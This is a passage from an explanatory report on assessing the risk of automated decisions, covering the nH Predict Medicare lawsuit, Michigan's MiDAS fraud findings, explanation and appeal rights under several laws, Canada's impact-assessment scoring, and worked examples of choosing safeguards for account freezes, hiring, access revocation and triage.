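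Social media posts have claimed that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate. Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, traces this claim to the plaintiffs' allegation that about 90 percent of appeals succeeded. The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. If both figures are right, the share of wrong denials could be anything from 0.18 to 99.98 percent, depending on how many of the unappealed denials were wrong. HHS OIG reports that naviHealth denied 14 percent of the nursing-facility requests it processed in June 2024 and that 97 percent of appeals against its denials succeeded. This is strong evidence of a problem with naviHealth's denials, but it does not isolate the effect of any software.

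According to the 2025 ruling, UnitedHealth denied using nH Predict at all, but by 2026 the dispute was over what it used the tool for. Its subsidiary Optum says that nH Predict supports care planning and that qualified physicians decide what is medically necessary, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. Potter cites reports of internal documents in which naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the predicted length, with possible discipline for staff who missed it. If that is accurate, the prediction largely determined the outcome, regardless of who signed the denial.

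UnitedHealth also argued that the patients could not sue because none had finished Medicare's four levels of appeal. The plaintiffs replied that finishing was practically impossible. They allege that when a patient won an appeal, UnitedHealth soon issued another denial, and that it paid the few claims that neared the last level, which ended those cases before a court could hear them. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim let the suit go ahead. His ruling shows that a formal right of appeal may not satisfy a court if nobody can complete the process. It does not establish that UnitedHealth did any of this, because he had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true.

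Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two that survive concern UnitedHealth's contracts, which promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The trial may therefore establish how much influence nH Predict had without establishing how often it was wrong. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) likewise requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the tool's design goals, its use, staff incentives and the company's AI review board, but not the tool's data, rules or source code. It also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing fits the plaintiffs' account, but the company introduced the contractor and the tool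 together, so it is unclear which one caused the increase.

In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the court gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of everyone affected, and said the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may have changed, because the judge later extended one deadline and asked both sides to propose new dates for others, according to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026) of 1 September. The judge also allowed UnitedHealth to amend its defence to invoke the filed rate doctrine, which broadly prevents customers from suing over prices that they paid under rates filed with a regulator. Prices matter here because the plaintiffs say, in the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), that UnitedHealth's use of nH Predict caused them to overpay for their insurance. Even if the plaintiffs win, the money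 will come years too late to provide the care that patients went without.

### Michigan's MiDAS system

An organisation that wants to know its true error rate has to recheck decisions that nobody appealed, as Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency eventually did. In October 2013 the agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared reports from unemployed people with reports from their employers. When the two did not match, the system could issue a finding of fraud without anyone reviewing the case.

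Many mismatches had innocent causes. For example, MiDAS could spread a worker's earnings evenly over a three-month quarter, so someone who worked in January, lost the job and properly claimed benefits in March would appear to have earned money in March without reporting it.

The system sent suspects a questionnaire and could find them guilty of fraud if they did not answer within ten days. Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended. The notices did not explain the evidence, and people had 30 days to appeal against a finding they might not have seen. The agency demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times that amount and 12 percent interest. A person who had received $5,000 could owe $25,000 before interest. The agency collected the money from wages and tax refunds.

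The agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in 2015, as lawsuits began. By August 2017 it had reviewed 62,784 findings made under the old system. MiDAS had made 40,195 of them alone, and the agency reversed 85 percent of those. Staff had played some part in the other 22,589, and the agency reversed 44 percent of those. Altogether, about 44,000 findings, or 70 percent, were wrong. The often-cited figure of 93 percent comes from an earlier review of 22,427 automatic findings.

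These are much better estimates than a reversal rate, because the review also covered people who had not appealed. But a person cleared of fraud may still have received too much money by honest mistake, so a reversed finding does not always mean that the agency owed the claimant the full benefit. The gap between 85 and 44 percent also does not measure what human review achieved, since the cases that reached staff may have been different from the start.

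By the time the review ended, the state had refunded about $21 million. Someone wrongly accused in late 2013 could have waited nearly four years for repayment. A refund did not make up for losing a home or going bankrupt while waiting, so claimants also sued for damages in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. The state fought the case for seven years, arguing first that they had sued too late and then that state law gave them no right to damages. It lost the second argument in Michigan's Supreme Court in July 2022 and agreed to pay $20 million that October. A court gave final approval in early 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS began. The settlement equals about $450 for each of the 44,000 wrong findings, although it covered only a smaller group whose money the state had taken.

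### Rights to an explanation and a challenge

Several laws now try to secure the conditions that failed in Michigan, mainly by giving people an explanation and a human reviewer.

| Law | Decisions covered | What the person can ask for | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | May 2018 |
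| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a chance to contest | Already in effect |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Significant adverse decisions based on most kinds of high-risk AI system | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 in the Act as published |
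| California's privacy regulations | Decisions on work, lending, housing, education or health care in which technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment | Notice, an explanation, and usually an opt-out or an appeal to a person | 1 January 2027 for businesses already using such technology |

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has the longest record in court. Lawyers used to disagree about whether Article 22 bans fully automated decisions or only lets people object to them. The EU's Court of Justice settled this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score had led a bank to refuse a loan. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, explains that the court read the article as a ban with exceptions. The organisation therefore has to justify the automation even if the person affected never discovers it. The court also held that producing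 a score can be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on that score, so an organisation cannot always avoid the rule by having an employee pass on someone else's score.

The second important ruling, in February 2025, concerned a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When she asked how it had assessed her, the company cited trade secrets. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used her data. A company that claims a trade secret must let a court or regulator weigh its interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation. Mike adds that if disclosure is only partial, people may still be unable to check a score for bias or error.

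Listing the data sources is not enough to explain a decision. In 2022 the Swedish regulator fined Klarna, a bank, partly because its privacy notice named the types of data behind its automated credit decisions but not the circumstances that always led to a refusal. The café owner would learn little from being told that their bank had used "transaction data", but could respond at once to "first payment to this supplier, three times your previous largest payment".

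Britain has moved in the other direction and now lets organisations automate more decisions, as long as people can find out and object. These rights cover few decisions if they apply only when no person is meaningfully involved. The ICO reports that 55 percent of AI applications in British financial firms involved some automated decision-making in 2024, but only 2 percent of the automated uses were fully autonomous. People dealing with public bodies can also learn about AI's role from a public register, where central government must publish details of algorithmic tools that significantly influence its decisions. The register listed more than 100 tools by November 2025.

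Article 86 of the AI Act closes part of this gap by covering decisions that a person makes based on an AI output. *Enlightenment 4.0* (Hospes, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Austrian government, points out that the article doesn't specify in detail what an explanation must contain. The article also gives no right to have the decision changed. It would cover a rejected job applicant but probably not the café owner, because the Act leaves systems that detect financial fraud out of the relevant high-risk category. Its start date is also uncertain. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems of this kind until as late as December 2027, and Article 86 has little to apply to until those rules define which systems count.

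California's regulations let a business refuse a request to opt out of automated decision-making if it offers an appeal to a person with the authority to overturn the decision. This is a sensible exchange for an applicant who cares more about getting the job than about keeping software out of the decision. A separate state law, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, requires a qualified clinician to make an insurer's decisions about medical necessity.

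None of these laws generally suspends a decision while the person challenges it. The GDPR gives organisations a month to respond to a request, and up to three in complex cases. That may be soon enough for someone disputing a credit score, but the café owner has 42 hours.

### From one appeal to everyone affected

Appeals correct few errors directly, but they can reveal faults that affect many people. The formula for random audits gives the chance that a fault leads to at least one appeal if the appeal rate replaces the error rate and the number of people affected replaces the sample size. With an appeal rate of 10 percent, a fault that has affected 22 people has a 90 percent chance of producing at least one appeal. With the 0.2 percent rate alleged in the nH Predict case, the fault would have to affect about 1,150 people to reach the same chance. If no one knows that there is anything to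 appeal, as in most hiring, the chance is close to zero however many people the fault affects.

The organisation benefits from this only if it asks why the appeal succeeded. Suppose the café owner wins because the supplier had recently changed banks, and the fraud software mistook its new account for a newly created business. The bank could simply reopen the owner's account and close the case. Instead, it should treat the appeal as evidence about other customers:

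1. **Find the cause.** An analyst checks whether the mistake was particular to this case, such as a mistyped number, or came from a shared rule, data source, threshold or version of the model.
2. **Stop the fault.** The bank switches off the faulty rule so that it does not freeze more accounts during the search.
3. **Search past decisions.** Staff correct the fault in a copy of the system and run old cases through it again. Any customer whose result changes may have suffered the same error, whether or not they appealed or met a deadline.
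4. **Correct the urgent cases first.** The bank starts with accounts that are still frozen and have wages or rent due.
5. **Follow the consequences.** It tells the customers what happened, refunds their charges and corrects any warning it sent to other banks.

Suppose the search finds 400 freezes. Some may be real frauds, so reopening every account without a check would be careless. Staff could first examine a random 60. If 59 of those accounts are legitimate, the bank can reopen the rest quickly and hold only the largest payments for individual checks. Asking all 400 customers to apply for a correction would be cheaper, but it would again miss people who never hear of the offer or cannot face the paperwork.

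An organisation loses this information if it concedes individual appeals to avoid attention, or if it records only "overturned" and not the reason. For the search, the bank also needs to have kept the inputs, score, threshold and model version for each decision. If it deletes them after 30 days, it will find only the customers whose accounts it froze in the past month.

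## Combining the factors into one assessment

A bank that reruns its old cases after a successful appeal learns how often its account freezes were wrong and how long it took to lift them. It still has to decide which safeguards the freezes need, based on how likely and how severe an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it or would detect it in time, and how much the AI output influences the decision.

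Governments, engineers and researchers have devised several ways to turn these factors into a rating.

| Method | Probability | Severity | Reversibility | Detectability | Influence | How it combines them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only through the error rate | Multiplies measured quantities |
| Canada's questionnaire | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Adds points |
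| EU AI Act | When adding uses | When adding uses | When adding uses | No | As an exemption | Lists high-risk uses |
| Failure mode and effects analysis | Yes | Yes | Only within severity | Yes | No | Multiplies ranks |
| Influence and consequence | No | Yes | Only within consequence | No | Yes | Rates the two together |

Expected harm covers the most factors, but many organisations lack the measurements it needs. The other methods rely mostly on judgment, so their results depend heavily on how they combine the answers.

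### Canada's questionnaire

Canadian federal departments have to complete a questionnaire before deploying an automated decision system. The answers place the system in one of four levels, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets the safeguards for each level. The 2023 text describes the levels largely by how reversible and long-lasting the effects are.

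| Level | Share of maximum score | Typical effects | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | The system alone |
| II | 26–50% | Likely reversible and short-term | The system alone |
| III | 51–75% | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person makes the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | A person makes the final decision |

Higher levels also require more outside review and more senior approval. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the rules apply even when the software only assists an officer who makes the final decision. A department therefore can't avoid them by having an official sign every case.

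The scoring does not ensure that a system with irreversible effects will end up in Level IV, although the level descriptions suggest it will. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. The impact area, which includes reversibility, duration and effects on rights, health and income, is worth at most 52. A system with the worst possible impact answers and no other points would score 31 percent (52 / 169), which would place it in Level II, where the system may decide alone.

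A real system would collect points in other areas too, but it would need about 35 more to reach Level III. Questions about data are worth up to 55 points, more than all the impact questions combined. The areas other than impact add up to 117 points, or 69 percent, so in principle a system could reach Level III without any impact points.

In the scheme's defence, scores in its different areas tend to rise together. Software that helps refuse people benefits will normally use personal information from several sources, so it also scores points for data. But a department cannot count on this overlap to ensure that a human makes every severe and irreversible decision.

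Two other scoring rules can lower a rating. A department that does not know the answer to a question has to choose the lowest-scoring option, which makes the system look safer. Departments also earn up to 77 mitigation points for consultation and for measures that reduce risk, and a department with at least 80 percent of those points deducts 15 percent from its risk score. For example, a system with 95 risk points scores 56 percent, which is Level III. If the department has 62 mitigation points, the score falls to about 81 points, or 48 percent, which is Level II, and a person no longer has to make the final decision. With 61 mitigation points, the system would stay in Level III.

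### A benefits model with 30 points

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* is a completed form that shows how the points add up. It covers a machine-learning model for unemployment benefits. Officers may have to recalculate a claim when new information arrives, and about 300,000 such tasks come up each year. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department planned to close the older claims in the "no change" group and send the rest to officers.

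The system scored 30 points under an older version of the form. The maximum on the Secretariat's earlier scoring page was 126, so the score was about 24 percent, which is Level I. Data questions contributed 18 of the 30 points. Seven questions about the effects of the decision contributed one point each because the department chose the mildest answer to each.

"Reversible" was one of those answers. If each step up the scale adds a point, "irreversible" would have scored four points, the same as the department received for connecting the model to other IT systems. The worst answers to all seven questions would have raised the total to 51 points, or 40 percent, which is still in Level II.

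The department called the effects reversible and brief on the grounds that the model would reduce the backlog and let officers concentrate on important cases. That describes the model's purpose but doesn't address what happens to someone whose claim it closes by mistake. Elsewhere on the form, the department gives the worst case as a person who is owed a higher benefit but whose claim the model marks as unchanged. The department could easily pay the difference later, but the person may never find out they are owed it. The department planned random manual checks and a recalculation for anyone who asked about their file. The random checks are the more valuable safeguard here, since people rarely ask about an error they don't know about.

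The form also states that the model identifies claims with no change "at a rate of 90%". This could mean that the model finds 90 percent of such claims, or that 90 percent of the claims it puts in that group belong there. The department would need the second figure to work out how many people lose money when it closes the claims in that group.

### What Canada changed in 2025

An early criticism, made in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023), was that the form asked subjective yes-or-no questions, such as "Are the stakes of the decision very high?", and left too little room for reasons. The officials who run the scheme call it a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, and they have revised it several times.

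The latest revision of the directive took effect in June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists better testing and monitoring, more detailed questions and more space for explanations among the changes. The government's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) drops the question about high stakes and adds one about the impact on people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks, which brings both kinds of error into the assessment. However, none of its risk questions concerns how often the system is wrong or how long an error would go unnoticed.

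The Government of Canada's consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), still required a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. It added that people must be able to override the system at every level, and that departments should record complaints, overrides and unexpected effects. It also rewrote the level descriptions so that each covers the risk of the setting and the data as well as the effects of the decision. The May 2026 scoring page likewise treats reversibility as one consideration among several, whereas the earlier page used reversibility and duration to distinguish the levels. The newer page describes the arithmetic more accurately but makes reversibility less prominent.

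A question about how long an effect lasts can also miss the harm of waiting. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared the government's assessment of a system that sorts visa applications by risk with applicants' discussions on Reddit in *Is This Not Enough?*, and found that the assessment did not adequately capture the effects of delay and uncertainty. Reddit users are not a representative sample of applicants, but the form itself shows the omission. If a visa arrives after a funeral, the delay may count as brief, although the applicant has permanently lost the chance to attend.

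### The AI Act's list of uses

The EU's AI Act sorts systems mainly by what people use them for. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including filtering job applications and prioritizing emergency calls or patients. Listed systems must meet the same main requirements, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, regardless of how reversible their effects are.

When the European Commission considers adding a use to the list, Article 7(2) requires it to consider how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome. The article also bars treating harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible, so a company can't call a violation of someone's rights reversible just because it can edit a database. But this rule also treats a brief, harmless delay to medical care the same as a fatal one if both count as adverse effects on health.

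A system's influence on the decision also matters. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it does not materially influence the decision. This includes software that performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a later assessment. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, so a hiring tool that scores applicants stays on the list even if its supplier describes the score as preparation for the recruiter.

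Of the four running examples, the list includes hiring and emergency triage, although a telephone health line might dispute whether its calls count as emergencies. The café owner's frozen account is not on the list, since the entry on creditworthiness excludes software that detects financial fraud. The engineer's lockout probably isn't either, because the Act lists safety components in the water supply but its introductory text excludes those used only for cybersecurity. Freezing the account or locking out the engineer can still do serious harm that nobody can undo, so a bank or water company should not treat a system's absence from the list as evidence of low risk.

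The proposed delay to December 2027 would cover both the duties for listed uses and the right to an explanation, so an organisation should check the current legal text before relying on the later date.

### Multiplying ranks

Neither Canada's questions nor the AI Act's list gives much weight to whether anyone would notice an error. Engineers have long included this in failure mode and effects analysis, a method used in cars, aircraft and factories. They list the ways in which a part could fail and rank each one from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. A 10 for detection means that nobody is likely to catch the failure. Multiplying the ranks gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000:

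risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

The method gives higher scores to errors that are harder to notice. Suppose the bank ranks a wrongful freeze 5 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 3 for detection, because customers usually notice. Multiplying the ranks gives 90. An employer gives a wrongful rejection the same ranks for severity and occurrence but a 10 for detection, because the applicant never finds out, so the score is 300.

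This calculation treats ranks as amounts, but they show only order. A failure ranked 8 is worse than one ranked 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. On one plausible scale, an occurrence rank of 3 might mean one case in 10,000 and a rank of 9 one case in ten. A failure ranked 9 would then be 1,000 times as common as one ranked 3, but the formula counts it as only three times as common.

Even the order of the results can depend on how someone numbered the scale. Suppose failure A has severity 2 and occurrence 6, and failure B has severity 5 and occurrence 3. If their detection ranks are equal, B ranks higher, because its severity times its occurrence is 15 and A's is 12. If the severity scale ran from 3 to 12 instead of from 1 to 10, the same failures would have severities of 4 and 7, and A would rank higher, with 24 to B's 21.

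American and German car industry bodies responded in 2019 by replacing the product of the ranks with a table in their joint handbook. The table assigns each combination of ranks a high, medium or low priority for action, with severity given the most weight. Multiplication is still sound when the numbers measure real quantities, as in the expected-harm formula, where a 2 percent error rate really is twice a 1 percent rate. An organisation should replace ranks with measurements where it can.

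### Influence and consequence

An organisation that has not yet used a system has few such measurements, but it can still ask how much the system would influence a decision and what would happen if the decision were wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration used these two factors in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI in drug development. It defined influence as how much the model's evidence contributes to the decision relative to the other evidence.

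Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, choose a form of human oversight based on how much influence the AI's outputs have and what the consequences of a wrong decision would be. When the risk is low, the system works on its own and a person monitors it ("human-on-the-loop"). When the risk is medium or high, a person takes part in the decisions ("human-in-the-loop"). For the most sensitive uses, people keep ultimate authority over the system and its aims ("human-in-command").

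These two factors are enough for an early decision about how much testing and oversight a system needs. A score that an analyst reads next to five other documents needs less testing than the same score used to freeze an account automatically. But the two factors do not show how often the system is wrong or whether a reviewer would notice, so an organisation has to add error rates and correction times once it has them.

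The framework can also mislead if someone rates a whole field instead of a class of decisions. Kandikatla and Radeljić give financial fraud detection as an example of where to use human-on-the-loop oversight, because periodic intervention can reduce risk without slowing the work. That level of oversight suits a text message asking a customer to confirm a payment, but not a freeze on the café owner's account before payday, because the monitor's next periodic check might come after the wages were due.

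### Points or minimum safeguards

A weakness of all scores that add points is that a low value for one factor can offset a high value for another. Suppose an assessor gives each of the five factors one to four points, with more points for greater risk.

| Error | Probability | Severity | Irreversibility | Difficulty of detection | Influence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank texts an honest customer for confirmation | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
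| A clerk approves software's suggestion to send a medical file to the wrong person | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 11 |

The totals are equal, but the bank needs at most a better-worded message, while the health service needs to stop the file before it is sent.

Another approach is to let irreversibility alone set a minimum safeguard. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme for AI agents, an agent may never take an irreversible action on its own, even if a mistake is unlikely and the action scores low on every other factor. The EDPS takes a broadly similar approach, recommending lighter oversight for low-risk processing and "fail-safe" oversight where the risk to people's rights is high.

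The objection to such minimums is that nearly every decision has some irreversible effect, even if it is only lost time. If each of these decisions required human approval, reviewers would have less time for the serious cases. The rule also gives staff a reason to label actions "reversible" to avoid the extra work. And it is little help in triage, where sending an ambulance and not sending one can both do permanent harm.

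A narrower rule avoids most of these problems. If a plausible error would cause a serious loss, and the organisation cannot reliably correct it in time, at least one safeguard must work before the loss occurs. This could be a hold, a check by someone with independent evidence, or the removal of a permission. The safeguard must come first because, under the prevention theorem, review after an irreversible action cannot limit its harm. The organisation can compare all other errors by expected harm, so that it does not neglect thousands of smaller losses.

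The rule still requires a judgment about what counts as serious and what counts as reliable. An organisation should write down both limits before it rates its systems. Otherwise it will be tempted to choose limits that its systems already meet.

### Whether assessors agree

If two competent assessors rate the same decision differently, the safeguard depends partly on who assessed it. How much assessors agree varies greatly with what they are rating.

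*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) reports unusually good agreement on the severity of security threats to a system that lets AI agents make payments. One researcher rated the threats, and eight other people then rated a selection of them. Their ratings led to the same severity band in 111 of 120 cases. The raters answered 21 narrower questions about each threat instead of choosing a band themselves, and the researchers calculated the band from the answers.

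Agreement was lower in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), in which two assessors rated the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 60 percent of 30 cases and were within one level of each other in almost all. Most disagreements were about controls for which the only evidence was a written description. An assessor of the bank's freezes would face the same problem if the bank had a written policy of answering complaints within a day but no record of how long its answers took.

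In Canada, a difference of one level can determine whether software may make a decision alone or a person must make it.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated the safety of AI responses about mental health, a more contested subject. Their agreement was "poor" by the usual threshold on every factor, and they disagreed most about the highest-stakes items. They disagreed because they held different views on what an AI system should do for someone in distress, not because they were careless. Averaging their scores would have produced a number that none of them believed, so an organisation in this position should record the disagreement and let a named person decide.

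High agreement between ratings can also be mostly due to chance. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) had an automated judge rate the risk of 57 clinical interactions twice. The ratings matched 88 percent of the time, but kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was only 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This can happen when nearly every case gets the same rating. Two people who each called a random 92 percent of cases "medium risk" would agree about 85 percent of the time.

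None of these tests had assessors rate how reversible a decision about a person was. The closest evidence is Waghmare and Sufi's review of "undo" labels, in which only about half of the ratings matched the draft. Organisations can improve their chances of a reliable assessment by asking assessors for specific facts, such as how many minutes staff take to restore access, instead of a general rating. They can also have two people complete the assessment separately and compare their answers before discussing them.

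### Whether assessments change decisions

There is even less evidence that assessments prevent harm. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments* reviewed research on older kinds of assessment, such as those of new regulations and of effects on health and the environment. The research suggests that officials often do the minimum and that the assessments miss their aims. Several studies found that officials started too late to consider alternatives. Much of this research comes from academic critics, and none of the assessments concerned AI. But an organisation that assesses an AI system after signing the contract will also have started too late to consider alternatives.

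Published assessments have some value even if they change nothing directly. The Canadian benefits department gave no real reason for calling its decisions reversible, and outsiders could see this only because the department had to publish the form. But neither the form nor the study by Das and colleagues shows whether the assessment led officials to make fewer mistakes or correct them sooner.

Governments are making assessments compulsory. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency requires federal agencies to assess the impact of certain uses of AI by 15 December 2026. Agencies could use this requirement to collect better evidence by recording error rates, correction times and safeguards before and after each assessment. If most assessments leave the planned safeguards unchanged, either the plans were already good or the assessments are a formality. A random audit of the decisions would help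 show which explanation is right.

### The four decisions assessed

The table below applies the narrower rule to the running examples. It uses the figures from earlier calculations. Most of them are invented, so a real organisation would have to replace them with its own.

| | Access | Fraud | Hiring | Triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Revoke all access after a suspicious login | Freeze an account after a flagged payment | Reject applicants whom software ranks low | Place a caller with possible heart symptoms low in the queue |
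| Influence | Total, because software acts alone | High, because an analyst has three minutes per flag | Total for applicants whom no recruiter reads | High until a nurse rings |
| Probability of error | 98% of flagged logins are genuine | 41% of flags are false for new payees, 98% for other payments | Unknown without an audit | Measurable from later hospital records |
| Severity | £150 of lost work on average, but possibly a water shortage | £200 on average, £3,000 just before payday | A lost chance at a job, or at many jobs if employers share a model | Death or lasting heart damage |
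| Reversibility | For 3 hours, until the tank runs low | For 42 hours, until wages are due | For about 4 weeks, until someone else accepts the job | For minutes to a few hours |
| Detection and correction | The engineer notices at once; restoring access takes 1 to 6 hours | The owner notices in about 6 hours; correction takes another 21 | Usually nobody notices | A nurse may ring only after 2 hours |
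| Safeguard | Pause the session and check identity, with an emergency override for the pump | Text most customers; for new payees, hold only payments of that kind and let wages through | Audit a random sample before rejections go out | Have a nurse ring within 10 minutes, or send an ambulance at once |
| Most disputable judgment | What a pause costs during a repair | How much customers' losses count | Who is suitable for the job | How much harm an unnecessary ambulance does |

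Assessors will not agree on everything in the last row, but they can check whether the disagreement affects the choice of safeguard. In the earlier calculation, pausing a session cost £103,430 a year, compared with £147,000 for revoking access at once. That calculation assumed that a pause costs an employee £1 and an undetected intruder does £50,000 of damage. If only one of these figures changes, pausing stays cheaper until the average cost of a pause reaches about £45 or the damage reaches about £72,000. If both rise, revoking access can become cheaper before either reaches its limit. For example, if a pause cost £30 and an intruder did £60,000 of damage, pausing would cost £151,850 a year. The company should therefore repeat the calculation with the engineers' highest plausible figure for a pause and the security team's highest plausible figure for damage. If pausing is still cheaper,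 the two teams don't need to settle the exact numbers. These costs are averages, though, so the company still needs the override for an engineer in the middle of restarting a pump.

In the bank example, the dispute over how to weigh customers' losses against the bank's matters even less. Suppose the bank could only freeze an account or release the payment. For first payments to new payees, freezing is cheaper unless a pound lost by a customer counts more than about three and a half times as much as a pound lost by the bank. For all other payments, freezing is cheaper only if a customer's pound counts for about two pence or less. Few people would defend either extreme, so a consumer group and the bank's fraud team could agree to freeze the first group and release the second without agreeing on how to weigh customers' losses. Accounts with wages due are different because freezing them costs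 much more, so the safeguard lets the wages through.

In hiring, disagreement about which applicants were wrongly rejected affects the measured error rate more than it affects the choice of safeguard. One recruiter may find three wrongly rejected applicants in a sample of 60, and another may find nine. The employer needs the audit either way, because without it nobody would find any. The employer should have both recruiters judge the same applications separately and interview the applicants they disagree about.

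On the earlier figures, waiting for a nurse to call the man with the aching jaw was better than sending an ambulance only if she could ring within 57 minutes. That limit rises to 114 minutes if an unnecessary ambulance does twice as much harm as assumed, and falls to about 29 if it does half as much. The decision is the same under all three assumptions if the nurse can ring within ten minutes, which favours waiting, or would take two hours, which favours the ambulance.
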